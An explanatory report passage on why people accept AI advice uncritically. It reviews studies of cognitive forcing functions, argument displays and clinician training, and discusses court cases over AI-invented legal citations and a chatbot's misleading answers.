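Some designers force users to deliberate, for example by hiding the AI's advice until the user has given an answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that in single decisions, such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, reduce uncritical acceptance of the AI's advice more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. They worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably most need prompting to deliberate.

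Participants in most judge-adviser experiments committed to an answer before seeing the advice and still accepted many wrong answers. Committing first doesn't give people any new knowledge.

Showing arguments for and against an AI's answer may help people who don't already know the answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they couldn't solve a science problem judged the AI's answer correctly 57% of the time when they saw arguments for both sides, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. For those who thought they might solve it given time, the figures were 64% and 47%. Participants who said they already knew the answer did worse with the arguments, at 62% compared with 80%. These subgroups are small, but an argument against a correct answer could plausibly make someone who was right doubt themselves.

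Training may not be enough either. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors given a version with planted errors did significantly worse than those given one without them. The sample is small, and because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

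The payment and feedback that Shaw and Nave used produced one of the clearest improvements in discrimination among the measures tested, but ordinary users rarely get either.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers have a strong incentive to check and an easy way to do it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, attorneys filed court papers citing judicial decisions that an AI system had invented. A federal court sanctioned them in June 2023. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have since punished lawyers for similar filings, and Nahar and colleagues mention a 2024 case in Texas.

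These lawyers should have checked, according to the formula. Suppose that looking up a case takes five minutes and always reveals whether it exists, and that a sanction is as bad for a lawyer as losing 100 hours of work. Checking is then worth the time even if only one citation in 1,000 is invented. Lawyers who skip it may think the chance of an invented case is practically zero, or they may never consider the question. A higher penalty would do little to change the behaviour of a lawyer who sees no risk.

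Courts have faulted the lawyers for not verifying these filings and have not accepted the tool's mistake as an excuse. Customers get more protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Making a company pay for its chatbot's errors shifts some of the incentive to check from customers to the company.

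The court cases show that professionals can fail to make an easy check when a lot is at stake, but counting them can't show how often this happens. A count includes only the invented citations that somebody caught, and there is no figure for how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. A thousand known cases would be 1% of 100,000 such filings, but 0.01% of ten million. The count could also rise because more lawyers use AI or because judges and opposing lawyers have started to look for invented cases, even if each lawyer is as careful as before. The count also mostly misses citations to real cases that don't support the lawyer's claim, because finding those errors means reading the cases.
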